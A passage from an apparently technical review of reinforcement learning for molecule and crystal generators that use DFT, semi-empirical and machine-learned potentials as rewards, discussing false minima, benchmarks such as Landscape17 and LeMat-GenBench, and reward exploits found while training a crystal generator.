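But forces are zero at every energy minimum, however high, and at the top of a barrier. A force-based reward can therefore score dimethyl ether as highly as ethanol, flat ammonia as highly as pyramidal ammonia, and two separate molecules as highly as one. It also gives a false minimum the full reward. Averaging over atoms hides local faults in large molecules. With the spring constant above, a carbon–carbon bond that is 0.1 Å too long pulls on each of its atoms with 2.7 eV/Å. If all the other forces are zero, the average is 0.52 eV/Å in a molecule of 18 atoms but only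 0.16 eV/Å in one of 181, the size of the largest molecule in one of the team's two datasets.

For QM9, a set of about 130,000 molecules with up to nine non-hydrogen atoms, Zhou and colleagues computed the forces using DFT with the hybrid functional B3LYP. This took 500 processor cores, while GFN2-xTB needed 15. They used only GFN2-xTB for the larger drug-like molecules of GEOM-drug. A failed DFT calculation received a reward of −5, far below the reward of about −0.25 at which they considered training complete.

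The table gives the QM9 results. "Correct valence" means every atom in the molecule has the right number of bonds. The program infers the bonds from the distances between atoms. "Valid" means the molecule passes the checks of RDKit, an open-source chemistry toolkit.

| Generator (QM9) | Correct valence | Valid | Novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.0% | 91.9% | 65.7% |
| Trained further on its own valid molecules | 89.5% | 93.2% | 81.5% |
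| Fine-tuned on DFT forces | 93.4% | 98.2% | 58.6% |
| Real molecules in the dataset | 95.2% | 97.7% | – |

Training the generator further on its own valid output, without forces, achieved about two-thirds of the improvement in valence. It also raised novelty, which the force reward lowered. Zhou and colleagues argue that lower novelty may be a good sign, because QM9 already lists nearly every stable molecule of its kind. That is reasonable for QM9 but would not justify lower novelty in a search for new molecules.

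On GEOM-drug, the share of atoms with correct valence rose from 81.3% to 87.5%, and validity rose from 91.9% to 99.2%. Only 86.5% of the real molecules in that dataset pass the validity check, so higher validity doesn't mean the generated molecules are more realistic.

None of these measures is an energy or a force. The closest to a physical check was a count, made with GFN2-xTB, of molecules with an average force below 0.2 eV/Å. The original generator had to produce 36,400 molecules to yield 10,000 that passed, and the fine-tuned one 19,400, so the pass rate rose from 27% to 52%. The team doesn't specify whether that generator was fine-tuned with rewards from DFT or GFN2-xTB. If it was GFN2-xTB, the test shows only that training increased the reward it was optimizing. Nobody relaxed the molecules with a more accurate method to see whether they were close to real minima, so the improvement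 in stability is not well supported, unlike the improvement in valence.

The objective has no KL penalty, and the clipping rule described earlier is the only limit on each update. When the team effectively switched clipping off, the reward rose quickly and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the original generator.

### Turning only the torsions

When the molecule is fixed and only its shape can vary, the designer can restrict the policy to changing torsion angles. Twisting around a single bond usually takes much less energy than stretching a bond or bending an angle, so torsion angles account for most of the differences between shapes. Alanine dipeptide, a common test molecule, has 22 atoms and 60 internal coordinates, but two torsion angles largely determine its energy. A policy that changes only torsions can't break bonds, so a force field is a reasonable reward.

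*Torsional Diffusion for Molecular Conformer Generation* (2022) trained such a sampler on energies from the MMFF force field. For unseen molecules with three to seven rotatable bonds, 32 of its samples were statistically equivalent to about 4.7 ideal ones at 300 K, compared with 2.1 for a conventional method that used five times as many steps.

In *Towards equilibrium molecular conformation generation with GFlowNets* (2024), Volokhova, Koziarski and colleagues compared three energy methods as rewards: GFN2-xTB, a related force field called GFN-FF, and the learned potential TorchANI. They trained a separate GFlowNet for each molecule. A GFlowNet is a generator trained to produce each object with probability proportional to its reward, rather than to find the single best one. With the reward $e^{-\beta E}$, its ideal output is the Boltzmann distribution.

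For three molecules with two torsions each, the GFlowNets closely matched the target distribution under all three energy methods. The team compared each GFlowNet only with the energy surface used to train it. The three surfaces differed in shape, and a sampler that closely matches its surface also reproduces that surface's errors. With more torsions, the GFlowNets followed GFN2-xTB and GFN-FF more closely than TorchANI. Volokhova and colleagues suggest that more accurate surfaces may be easier to learn, but a surface could also be easy to learn because it is too smooth.

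The training limits how much reward a false minimum can earn, which offers some protection. For each molecule, the team computed the energies of 10,000 random shapes and treated any energy below the 1st percentile as equal to it. An absurdly low energy therefore earns no more than one at the limit. However, the limit also hides real differences among the best shapes. A molecule with 12 torsions and three preferred angles for each has 531,441 combinations, and 1% of those is more than 5,000.

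In *Torsional-GFN*, Néhale Ezzine, Volokhova and colleagues (2025) trained one GFlowNet for six molecules, using the force field MMFF94s for the reward. The correlation between the logarithms of sampling probability and reward was 0.55 to 0.97 for the training molecules, but −0.06 and 0.37 for two new ones. Néhale Ezzine and colleagues also object to the usual practice of holding bond lengths and angles fixed. Real bonds vibrate, and the bond lengths usually taken from RDKit vary much less than real ones.

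### Moving every atom

In *Adjoint Sampling*, Havens, Miller and colleagues (2025) tested torsion-only and all-atom generators on the same task. They trained both on 24,477 drug-like molecules from the SPICE dataset, supplying each molecule's elements and bonds but no 3D structures. Almost all the information about geometry came from eSEN, a learned potential.

The generator starts from a fixed point and takes many small random steps, each with a learned push $u$. The potential then computes the slope of the energy at the final structure $X_1$, and the program stores both. Next, the program makes many noisy intermediate versions $X_t$ of the stored structures and adjusts the push to minimize

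$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\left\|u(X_t,t)+\sigma(t)\nabla g(X_1)\right\|^2\right], \qquad g(x)=\frac{E(x)}{\tau}+\ln p_\text{base}(x),$$

where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, $\tau$ the temperature, and $p_\text{base}$ the distribution that the random steps would produce without any push. In theory this converges to the Boltzmann distribution. Each energy calculation serves many updates, but the all-atom version still needed about 5 million of them, far too many for DFT. And unlike the policies described so far, this generator learns from the slope of the energy as well as from finished samples, so it can follow the slope into a false minimum more directly.

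The all-atom version can also turn one molecule into another, because the energy surface has minima for every way of bonding the same atoms. Turning dimethyl ether into ethanol would count as an improvement of 51 kJ/mol. Havens and colleagues therefore add a penalty,

$$E_\text{reg}=\sum_\text{bonded}\max\left(r_{ij}-\gamma d_{ij},\,0\right)+\sum_\text{not bonded}\max\left(\frac{d'_{ij}}{\gamma}-r_{ij},\,0\right),$$

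where $d_{ij}$ is the longest plausible bond between two atoms, $d'_{ij}$ the shortest plausible distance without a bond, and $\gamma \ge 1$ allows some slack. This brings back a force field's list of bonds, but the penalty is zero for any intact molecule, so the potential still determines the exact bond lengths. The torsion version needs no penalty. It takes bond lengths and angles from RDKit and can't change them.

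The team tested the generators on 80 unseen molecules from SPICE and 80 from GEOM-DRUGS. Recall is the share of known low-energy shapes that have a generated shape within 1.25 Å, and precision is the share of generated shapes within 1.25 Å of a known one. Each cell gives the percentage before and after relaxation with eSEN.

| Method | Recall, SPICE | Precision, SPICE | Recall, GEOM-DRUGS | Precision, GEOM-DRUGS |
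|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDKit's own rules | 72.7 → 81.6 | 69.7 → 74.5 | 63.5 → 71.7 | 69.8 → 75.4 |
| Torsions only | 85.1 → 88.3 | 70.4 → 74.7 | 72.9 → 76.6 | 67.9 → 71.9 |
| All atoms | 82.2 → 94.1 | 49.1 → 62.8 | 60.9 → 79.1 | 28.4 → 47.9 |
| All atoms, pretrained on RDKit structures | 89.4 → 96.7 | 65.9 → 77.2 | 73.0 → 87.0 | 45.1 → 62.0 |

The SPICE reference shapes came from a semi-empirical search followed by relaxation with DFT, so this test is more independent than RLPF's. Replacing eSEN with another learned potential, MACE-OFF, changed the results little, but both were trained on the same kind of DFT data and could share its errors.

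Restricting the policy to torsions helped most when its output was not relaxed afterwards. Without relaxation or pretraining, the torsion version was better on every measure, and its precision on GEOM-DRUGS was more than twice as high. After relaxation, the all-atom version had higher recall, meaning it found more of the known shapes. One reason may be that the torsion version has to take ring shapes from RDKit. A chemist who can filter out bad candidates will usually prefer higher recall, while a program that uses the shapes directly needs precision.

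If a designer knows that a change is never wanted, ruling it out is safer than penalizing it, because a penalty has to outweigh every error in the potential that could favor the change. That option isn't available to a generator like RLPF's, which has to choose the atoms and bonds itself.

A better starting distribution can replace some of the pretraining. In *Adjoint Schrödinger Bridge Sampler*, Liu, Choi and colleagues (2025) start the all-atom generator from a random cloud of atoms instead of a single fixed point. With a stricter limit of 1.0 Å and no pretraining, recall on SPICE rose from 56.8% to 74.1% before relaxation and from 82.4% to 88.7% after it. They do not compare precision, where the all-atom version had been weakest.

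### Folded shapes in vacuum

A policy that can change only torsions can still fold a molecule too tightly, because molecules fold by turning their torsions. The risk comes from computing energies in vacuum, where a molecule's polar groups can form hydrogen bonds only with one another. One such bond typically lowers the energy by about 5 kcal/mol, which at room temperature would make a folded shape about 4,600 times as common as an otherwise equal open one. In water, the open shape can form hydrogen bonds with the solvent instead. If folding then lowers the energy by only 1 kcal/mol, the ratio falls to about 5.

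Alanine dipeptide, for example, favours a shape closed by an internal hydrogen bond when isolated, but more extended shapes in water. Volokhova and colleagues trained on this molecule with vacuum energies, and Liu and colleagues with an energy that treats water as a continuous medium. Neither team compared the two energies, so neither measured how far a vacuum reward shifts a generator towards folded shapes.

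The Adjoint Sampling benchmark also can't show whether a generator folds molecules too readily. The DFT settings that Havens and colleagues list for their reference shapes include no solvent, so such a generator would match references with the same bias. Adding an approximate solvent term to GFN2-xTB or a force field takes little extra computing time, but a learned potential trained on isolated molecules needs a separate correction or new training data.

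## False minima in machine-learned potentials

A learned potential is fitted to DFT only at its training structures. Away from them, no DFT data constrain its energies, so some are too high and others too low. A search for low energies ends up at structures whose energies are too low.

### A good fit that fails further out

A single bond is enough to show the problem. Suppose its energy follows the Morse curve,

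$$E(x) = D\left(1-e^{-ax}\right)^2,$$

where $x$ is the change in bond length, $D$ = 4 eV is the energy needed to break the bond, and $a$ = 2 per Å. Someone who has data only near equilibrium could describe them very well with a cubic:

$$E_\text{fit}(x) = D\left(a^2x^2 - a^3x^3\right).$$

| Change in bond length | Morse curve (eV) | Cubic (eV) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.10 Å | 0.196 | 0.192 |
| +0.10 Å | 0.131 | 0.128 |
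| +0.75 Å | 2.41 | −4.50 |

Within 0.1 Å of equilibrium, the cubic is wrong by about 4 meV at most, so it would score very well on a test set from that range. But a relaxation that starts with the bond stretched by more than 0.33 Å pulls the atoms apart, and the energy falls without limit. A neural network's energy usually levels off or turns upwards again instead, and where it turns upwards there is a false minimum.

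The fit can also fail when atoms come too close together. In a DFT relaxation, strong repulsion keeps atoms apart, so the training data contain almost no overlapping atoms and few examples of the repulsion the potential needs to reproduce. If the predicted energy happens to fall as atoms at short distances move closer, they collapse onto one another.

Real structures have far more than one coordinate, so no dataset can cover every direction. *Regularised Atomic Body-Ordered Permutation-Invariant Polynomials for the Construction of Interatomic Potentials* (van der Oord, Csányi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a silicon potential with a very large and varied training set. Its results were reasonable away from that data, but its energies for some defects missing from the training set were wrong by up to 20%.

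### False minima and false barriers

Besides false minima, a faulty surface can have false barriers, which keep a search from reaching a real minimum. *How to validate machine-learned interatomic potentials* (Morrow, Gardner and Deringer, 2022) illustrates both with simulations of amorphous silicon under pressure. In the reference simulation, the silicon collapses and then crystallizes into a form with eight neighbours per atom. With a traditional potential, a false barrier keeps the silicon close to its original low-density form, probably because the formula favours four neighbours per atom. With one candidate learned potential, the silicon gets stuck in a false minimum, a disordered structure with ten or more neighbours per atom.

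False minima are easier to detect than false barriers. When a search falls into a false minimum, the structure appears in the results, and a DFT calculation can then show that it is wrong. A false barrier keeps the real structure out of the results, so there is nothing to check. Checking a generator's best candidates with DFT can therefore remove false discoveries but can't recover missed ones.

### Surfaces that are too soft

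The first widely used universal potentials were trained mostly on relaxations in the Materials Project, which stay close to energy minima. Deng, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning*, found that this made the energies predicted by three of them, M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0, rise too slowly away from the minima. All three mostly underestimated the energies of 147 surfaces and about 130 point defects. They also predicted vibrations that were too slow for more than 90% of 229 materials, and their barriers for moving a magnesium ion through a crystal were wrong by 0.30 to 0.49 eV on average, mostly too low.

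To measure the softening, the team plotted each potential's forces against DFT forces for structures taken from simulations at 1,000 K. A slope of 1 would mean no softening. For more than 90% of 1,000 compounds, the slope was below 1 with every potential.

Softening works against a search because it makes strained or defective structures look too stable. With a slope of 0.86, a structure 100 meV/atom above its relaxed form would appear only about 86 meV/atom above it. This slightly weakens the pressure towards good geometry when the reward scores crystals without relaxing them.

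Much of the softening is easy to correct. Multiplying the energy by a constant scales every force by the same factor, and one DFT calculation is enough to fit the constant. For the compound Li₂B₃PO₈, this correction raised CHGNet's slope from 0.859 to 0.965 and cut its average force error from 0.190 to 0.166 eV/Å. Retraining all of CHGNet's parameters on ten structures reduced the error to 0.125 eV/Å. But both corrections used data from the compound being tested, and a generator may propose thousands of different compounds.

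More training data reduces softening but doesn't eliminate it. Deng and colleagues point to Google DeepMind's GNoME potential, which still showed some softening after training on 89 million structures. Marcial and colleagues found a similar pattern in newer potentials. For a family of lithium borides, these potentials gave a curve of energy against composition with only 60–85% of the curvature that PBE gives.

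### One minimum that becomes two

Softening alone doesn't create false minima, because multiplying a surface by a positive number leaves its minima where they are. A new minimum requires the curvature to change sign. Near a minimum, the energy along one direction is roughly

$$E(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2 + cx^4, \qquad c > 0.$$

If $k$ is positive, the only minimum is at $x = 0$. If the potential makes $k$ negative, that point becomes a small hump with a false minimum on either side, at $x = \pm\sqrt{-k/4c}$, each $k^2/16c$ deep.

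Liu, Wang and Shen (2026), in *Local topology hallucinations in universal machine-learned interatomic potentials*, tested for this error in MACE, CHGNet and a newer M3GNet. For each crystal, they picked the directions in which the potentials predicted the lowest curvature and recalculated the curvature with PBE. When two potentials predicted positive curvature and the third negative, PBE agreed with the majority in 55 of 57 cases. When two predicted negative curvature and the third positive, PBE agreed with the majority in only 5 of 56. When all three predicted negative curvature, PBE confirmed it in 5 of 14 cases. These figures cover only the softest directions, where errors are most likely, so they don't give the error rate for a typical direction.

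In LiGe₂S, MACE predicted two separate structures with a barrier of about 12 meV/atom between them. Relaxing both with PBE produced the same structure. Of ten such minima from several compounds and potentials, nine disappeared in this way, and the tenth was essentially the original crystal.

These minima are shallow, so they would add little to an energy reward. They could do more harm to a score such as mSUN, because one real crystal would count as two different metastable ones. A quick test is to displace the atoms by 0.01 Å in each direction, compute the PBE forces and see whether they push the atoms back. This test rejected 9 of 12 predicted instabilities. However, a newer potential, SevenNet-Omni, avoided all three false instabilities on which the team tested it.

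### Landscape17

An average error over test structures can easily miss extra minima, so several groups now map the energy surface. Parackal, Armiento and Trybel (2026), in *Symmetry-restricted energy landscapes as a benchmark for machine learned interatomic potentials*, plot the surfaces from learned potentials and DFT side by side for crystals, using symmetry to limit the number of coordinates. Cărare, Thiemann and colleagues (2025), in *Global properties of the energy landscape*, map whole surfaces for six small molecules with a hybrid functional, which took more than 100,000 processor hours. Their dataset, Landscape17, contains 28 minima and 67 transition states, which are the highest points on the easiest routes between minima.

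They then explored the surfaces of seven learned potentials with the same algorithms. They trained three, NequIP, Allegro and MACE, separately for each molecule, using 950 structures from simulations of its motion. The other four, ANI-2x, AIMNet2, MACE-MP-0b3 and SO3LR, were already trained on large datasets. They used GFN2-xTB as a comparison.

The search changed only torsion angles before each relaxation, so it should have left the bonds intact. The team called a structure unphysical if its bonds differed from those of the starting molecule or if a hydrogen atom had more than one bond. All seven learned potentials produced unphysical minima. A change in bonding doesn't by itself prove that a minimum is false, because the real surface also has minima for other molecules made of the same atoms, but the same search with GFN2-xTB produced no unphysical minima.

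The potentials also missed many real features. None reproduced more than 33 of the 67 transition states, where a match had to be within 0.3 Å of the DFT structure and connect the same two minima. Even without the unphysical structures, every learned potential had more minima than DFT. A few of the extra minima could be real, since the team searched each learned surface from 20 starting points but could run only one long DFT search per molecule, followed by a manual check.

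The team then retrained NequIP, Allegro and MACE after adding as many as 500 structures from the DFT paths between minima to their training data. The table gives MACE's average energy error for each whole molecule.

| Molecule | DFT minima | DFT transition states | Error on simulation structures (meV) | Error on paths (meV) | Error on paths after adding path data (meV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
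| Ethanol | 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Malonaldehyde | 2 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Salicylic acid | 7 | 11 | 0.7 | 127.4 | 2.1 |
| Azobenzene | 2 | 4 | 0.6 | 412.7 | 1.9 |
| Paracetamol | 4 | 9 | 1.2 | 271.3 | 1.1 |
| Aspirin | 11 | 37 | 2.2 | 492.3 | 14.6 |

For aspirin, the error was 2.2 meV on the standard test but more than 200 times as large on the paths between minima. Adding path data to the training set nearly eliminated the path error and helped the potentials find more of the real minima, but it also increased the number of unphysical ones. Correct energies along the paths don't prevent new false minima from forming elsewhere. Cărare and colleagues suggest that additional data can make the learned surface rougher.

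A surface without false minima can still be inaccurate. At low temperature, GFN2-xTB's estimate of the average time salicylic acid takes to change shape was wrong by a factor of about 1,000. In a search, this error may be safer than a false minimum, because it doesn't lead to an impossible molecule.

When a designer knows which bonds the molecule should have, a program can discard most of these false minima by checking the relaxed structure against a list of those bonds, but no such list exists when a generator chooses the bonds itself.

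### Twelve potentials and twelve crystals

The 2026 study by Marcial and colleagues used learned potentials more as a materials designer would. For each of twelve nonmagnetic compounds, they gave each universal potential only the formula and the number of atoms, and had an evolutionary algorithm search for the most stable structure. Each search started from 100 random structures and ran for 100 generations, which required about 10,000 relaxations. In each generation, 60% of the new structures combined two parents, 20% were altered copies of one parent and 20% were random. If a search missed the most stable structure known from DFT, the team repeated it up to four times.

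They then pooled the low-energy structures from all the searches, relaxed the pool with each potential, and relaxed the results again with DFT. The ranking error for $N$ structures of one compound is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(E_n^\text{potential}-E_n^\text{DFT}-\overline{\Delta E}\right)^2},$$

where $\overline{\Delta E}$ is the average difference between the two methods. Subtracting it removes any offset that all the structures share.

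The table leaves out the layered compound CYI, whose many nearly identical structures made the ranking unreliable. The third column gives the number of compounds, out of the ten other than AgClO₄, for which the DFT ground state came out lowest. The fourth gives the average number of candidates per compound that DFT relaxed into the ground state, so a high value means many duplicates. The last column gives the energy of the best AgClO₄ structure relative to the known one.

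| Potential | Ranking error (meV/atom) | Ground state lowest (of 10) | Candidates that became the ground state | Best AgClO₄ structure (meV/atom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EquiformerV3 | 3.4 | 9 | 1.1 | −180 |
| EquiformerV2 | 4.2 | 8 | 13.4 | −185 |
| PET-OAM | 4.3 | 9 | 1.2 | −160 |
| eSEN | 4.5 | 10 | 1.1 | −187 |
| MACE-mh-1 | 9.2 | 9 | 1.1 | −206 |
| Orb-v3 | 9.6 | 10 | 1.1 | −190 |
| SevenNet | 9.9 | 10 | 1.4 | −206 |
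| GRACE | 11.7 | 7 | 1.1 | −211 |
| PET-MAD | 15.9 | 9 | 1.4 | −157 |
| MACE-MATPES | 18.3 | 7 | 1.1 | about −10,000 |
| MatterSim | 21.7 | 10 | 1.0 | −179 |
| M3GNet | 22.5 | 1 | 1.1 | −221 |

Apart from M3GNet, the potentials did well on these ten compounds. Several of the misses were small. GRACE, for example, put competing structures no more than 3.4 meV/atom below the correct ones. For MgB₃C₃, the searches with EquiformerV3 and PET-OAM never reached the right structure, possibly by chance. The ranking errors of the best potentials were smaller than the typical differences between PBE, PBEsol and r2SCAN. For Na₂CN₂, the answer counted as correct was itself a PBE error, as an earlier section explained.

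The ranking errors cover only structures within 100 meV/atom of the lowest-energy structure and exclude AgClO₄. They measure how well a potential orders reasonable candidates, but not how often it produces unreasonable ones.

### Silver perchlorate

In the known crystal structure of silver perchlorate, AgClO₄, each chlorine atom is bonded to four oxygens. With all twelve potentials, the search instead favoured structures in which some of the oxygen had separated from the chlorine and formed O₂ molecules. Eleven potentials gave such structures energies 157 to 221 meV/atom below that of the known structure, and MACE-MATPES gave an energy about 10,000 meV/atom below it. Marcial and colleagues conclude that the training data contain too few solids with molecular oxygen for the potentials to predict that these structures are unstable.

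The figure for MACE-MATPES is certainly wrong. Separating tungsten, the most strongly bound metal, into individual atoms takes about 8,900 meV/atom, so no rearrangement of AgClO₄ could release 10,000 meV/atom. The error may come from atoms collapsing onto one another.

The other eleven results may be less wrong than they look, because silver perchlorate releases energy when it decomposes into silver chloride and oxygen gas. The measured heats of formation are about −31 kJ/mol for AgClO₄ and −127 kJ/mol for AgCl, so decomposition releases 96 kJ/mol, or about 166 meV/atom, which is within the range the potentials predicted. PBE also binds O₂ too strongly, which would make such structures look even more stable. The known crystal persists because breaking the chlorine–oxygen bonds takes a lot of energy, but an evolutionary search can bypass that barrier. Some of the O₂ structures could therefore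 be real minima on the PBE surface, and relaxing them with PBE would show whether they are.

These minima would be a problem for a generator whether they are false or real. If they are false, the reward contains an error shared by every potential in the study. If they are real, the reward doesn't exclude an unwanted material, a crystal of silver chloride with oxygen trapped inside. Energy above hull might not exclude it either, because it is measured relative to a mixture of silver chloride and oxygen, and a crystal that closely resembles this mixture could score as almost stable.

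### Progress since M3GNet

Landscape17 and the crystal searches seem to conflict on how good learned potentials are because they count different things. Landscape17 includes unphysical minima at any energy, whereas the crystal searches mainly detect those low enough in energy to compete with the correct structure. A surface can therefore have many false minima and still do well in the crystal searches.

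Potentials have improved substantially on the crystal test. M3GNet, from 2022, gave the correct structure the lowest energy for one of the ten compounds, while the other potentials did so for seven to ten. They even succeeded with recently proposed structure types. Marcial and colleagues explain that two of these, in Li₃Sn and Pd₅Sn₃, consist of familiar local arrangements of atoms. The potentials therefore generalize well to new combinations of known arrangements, but this doesn't show that they can handle unfamiliar ones.

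If the O₂ structures are false, AgClO₄ shows that potentials with very different designs can all fail on the same unfamiliar fragment. The PBE checks by Liu and colleagues are firmer evidence of shared errors, although they cover only three potentials. Both studies fixed the formula in advance, so success on ten chosen compounds is weak evidence of how badly a potential could fail when a generator chooses its own elements.

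### Building in repulsion

One remedy for collapsing atoms is to give the potential separate terms for pairs and triplets:

$$E = \sum_i E_1(i) + \sum_{i<j} E_2(r_{ij}) + \sum_{i<j<k} E_3(r_{ij},r_{ik},r_{jk}) + \dots$$

The pair term depends on a single distance, so a few DFT calculations can cover its whole range, including very short distances. A general many-atom function would need examples of overlapping atoms in every kind of surroundings. Van der Oord and colleagues report that explicit pair and triplet terms can prevent the worst errors at short distances. Their own potentials use separate terms for groups of up to five atoms, so each term depends on at most ten distances, and the researchers penalize fits that vary too sharply. These potentials worked better on new structures than a standard learned potential that fitted all of an atom's surroundings at once.

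However, a repulsion term only helps when atoms are too close. The atoms in an O₂ molecule are a normal bond length apart, so the term cannot rule out the structures found for AgClO₄.

### Smoother surfaces

Some potentials save time by predicting forces directly instead of calculating them as the slope of the energy. The forces may then not match any energy surface. As a result, moving the atoms around a closed loop can appear to create energy, and a relaxation can stop at a point that isn't an energy minimum. Of the twelve potentials in the crystal study, only EquiformerV2 predicts forces directly. It had the second-lowest ranking error, but an average of 13.4 of its candidates per compound were the same ground state. Its energy for zinc also jumped by about 5 meV/atom as the crystal's shape changed gradually.

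EquiformerV3 reduced the number of duplicates to 1.1. It derives forces from the energy, but its developers also made its cutoff more gradual. With an abrupt cutoff, the energy jumps whenever an atom enters or leaves another's neighbourhood, and each jump can create a small dip. A gradual cutoff reduces an atom's contribution to zero before it leaves. The new version also has other changes, including to the grid calculations that earlier work blamed for such jumps, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped most.

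A smooth potential energy surface can still have its minima in the wrong places. In *Benchmarking Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials on Elemental Systems*, Tahmasbi, Knüpfer and colleagues (2025) searched for the crystal structures of 15 elements with five potentials. PET-MAD had the smoothest surface and the fewest failed relaxations, but generally found the smallest share of known structures. For tellurium, relaxations ran smoothly with all five potentials, yet none found the known structures. For magnesium, many relaxations failed, but four potentials still found every known structure.

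### Training data far from equilibrium

Adding strained, hot and compressed structures to the training data addresses the cause most directly. There is good evidence that this corrects softening, but Landscape17 shows that it can add false minima while improving energies.

A comparison in the crystal study suggests that broader training data can help prevent false minima. MatterSim is based on the same architecture as M3GNet, but its training set has 17 million structures instead of 0.2 million, including many at high temperatures and pressures. Their ranking errors are almost the same, at 21.7 and 22.5 meV/atom, but MatterSim put the right structure lowest in energy for all ten compounds and M3GNet for only one. The team had measured M3GNet's ranking error on sensible candidates found with eSEN, because M3GNet's own searches produced so many false minima. Only MatterSim was safe to search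 with, despite the similar ranking errors. MatterSim also has about four times as many parameters, so the training data may not explain all of the improvement.

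## A crystal generator that exploited its learned potential

The crystal searches in the previous section fixed the chemical formula in advance, but Prakash and colleagues let the policy choose the elements too. While developing the reward, they recorded five exploits that raised it without producing better materials, and they changed the reward after each one. Most of these exploits had little to do with errors in the learned potential.

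### Choosing the elements

The generator, OMatG, had already been trained on MP-20, a set of known crystals from the Materials Project. It starts with atoms that have no assigned element, at random positions in a random unit cell, then moves the atoms and reshapes the cell in 63 small steps. At one of those steps, it also assigns each atom an element, drawn once from a predicted probability distribution. The exact probability of each draw is known, so training can directly raise or lower the chance of picking fluorine, for example. Höllmer and Martiniani had applied reinforcement learning to the same generator but kept each crystal's composition fixed, so their policy could improve only the geometry.

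In each of 750 training iterations, the program generated four groups of 16 crystals. It relaxed each crystal with the universal potential UMA, computed the reward, and compared the rewards within each group using the GRPO formula given earlier. A run evaluated about 48,000 crystals and took about eight hours on one graphics processor.

Relaxation was necessary because atoms in the raw crystals were typically about 1 Å from their relaxed positions. A stability score for the raw crystals would mostly have measured this misplacement. A novelty score would also have been nearly useless, because almost every raw crystal would have received full credit for being new. At most 0.2% of raw crystals matched a known structure, compared with 4–13% after relaxation.

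### What mSUN counts

The main results come from *LeMat-GenBench* (Betala, Gleason and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark to which each team submits 2,500 generated crystals. The benchmark first discards crystals that fail basic validity checks, for example because two atoms are closer than 0.7 Å or because the charges can't balance. Three potentials, Orb, MACE and UMA, then score the rest, each using a hull computed with that same potential.

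mSUN is the share of the 2,500 crystals that pass three tests at once. "Metastable" has the usual limit of 0.1 eV/atom above the hull. "Unique" means that the crystal doesn't repeat an earlier one in the submission, and "novel" that it matches none of about 5.3 million structures in a reference collection called LeMat-Bulk. The benchmark counts crystals on or below the hull separately, as SUN (stable, unique and novel), so no crystal belongs to both sets.

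Prakash and colleagues write that the stability test requires at least two of the three potentials to agree, while Betala and colleagues describe averaging the three hull distances. The difference matters when a search exploits errors, because one potential with a huge downward error can pull the average below the limit but can't meet the two-of-three requirement by itself. After the study, in November 2026, the maintainers of the leaderboard on LeMaterial's *LeMat-GenBench* page recomputed its energies with a corrected set of potentials, so the study's scores may not match current ones.

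A method can score competitively on this kind of metric without a learned generator. Prakash and colleagues cite work by Szymanski and Bartel in which simple enumeration, such as putting random elements into known crystal templates, matched generative models. A known element in an unfamiliar arrangement can pass all three tests, so the metric doesn't require a new compound either.

### Small movements and strong bonds

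The team first rewarded crystals that moved little during relaxation. Like the force reward for molecules described earlier, this reward does not depend on how high in energy a minimum is. With a loose criterion for when a relaxation was finished, the policy produced crystals that hardly moved but had implausible energies. With a strict one, the rewards within a group differed by only about 0.045 Å, which was noise, and learning stopped. The team then switched to a reward based on energy.

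They tried formation energy as the reward next, and after 350 iterations its median had fallen to −2.31 eV/atom. But the median crystal was 1.08 eV/atom above the hull, the worst result among the runs they compared. The share of crystals containing fluorine had risen from 14% to 91%, and the share containing ytterbium from 1% to 73%.

Fluorides scored well on this reward because fluorine binds strongly to most metals. Nearly any metal fluoride is far more stable than its separate elements, even one that would release a lot of energy by decomposing into other fluorides. Cs₂LiYbF₆, one of the policy's products, is stable only if its energy is lower than that of a mixture of the simple fluorides of caesium, lithium and ytterbium, which are also strongly bound. The exploit would have worked even with a perfectly accurate potential.

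Crystal-GFN, a generator designed to train on rewards such as formation energy, shows a similar pattern. In the benchmark's original results for twelve generators, it had the lowest average formation energy, −1.30 eV/atom, and the highest average distance above the hull, 2.09 eV/atom. None of its crystals was metastable, but the benchmark scored them without relaxation, so rough geometry probably contributed.

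Replacing formation energy with energy above hull removed the incentive to make fluorides just because they are strongly bound. The policy then began to exploit the hull.

### Too few competing phases

The first version of the hull reward had no upper limit, so the reward kept increasing the further a crystal was below the hull. The policy came to generate a narrow family of lithium–oxygen crystals that UMA predicted to be far below the hull, even though UMA had also supplied the hull's energies. The team then added the cut-off at the hull described earlier.

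This removed the reward for being far below the hull, but a crystal could still score well by being close to a hull built from few phases. The policy then shifted towards compounds of oxygen and fluorine slightly above such hulls. These compounds also scored well on a geometry term that was still part of the reward. Over 750 iterations, the share of its output containing fluorine rose from 11% to 59%. The median number of reference phases in the hulls for its crystals fell to three.

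With so few references, a small distance above the hull shows only that a crystal is nearly as stable as the phases someone has calculated. When Betala and colleagues replaced MP-20 with the much larger LeMat-Bulk as the reference for the hull, the share of crystals from the generator PLaID++ that counted as stable fell from 27.2% to 6.4%.

Prakash and colleagues tried to stop the drift with a KL penalty for moving the choice of elements away from the original generator. With a weight of 0.005, the fluorine share in a separate evaluation still rose from 12% to 60%. The penalty was very weak, however. A change from 12% to 60% requires a KL divergence of at least

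$$0.60 \ln\frac{0.60}{0.12} + 0.40 \ln\frac{0.40}{0.88} \approx 0.65,$$

which at that weight costs about 0.003, while typical advantages are around 1. The run therefore doesn't show that a strong penalty would have failed. Later runs used a weight ten times as high for the elements, which was still light, and it didn't prevent the single-element exploit described below. A much stronger penalty might have, but it would probably also have blocked many of the useful changes in composition.

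Withholding credit from crystals with sparse hulls, the rule mentioned earlier, worked better. A hull is called sparse here if it has fewer than 12 reference phases, counting only phases within 1 meV/atom of the hull that contain no elements other than the candidate's. Under this rule, the fluorine share fell from 12% to 7%, and oxides rich in copper and silver replaced the oxygen–fluorine compounds. The median number of references stayed near 32.

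### Old elements in new cells

Withholding credit made the last exploit possible, because a skipped crystal had an advantage of zero and training never pushed the policy away from it. The policy could also get stuck. If fewer than two of a group's 16 crystals had enough references, the program gave the whole group an advantage of zero, so a policy that mostly produced crystals on sparse hulls received little correction.

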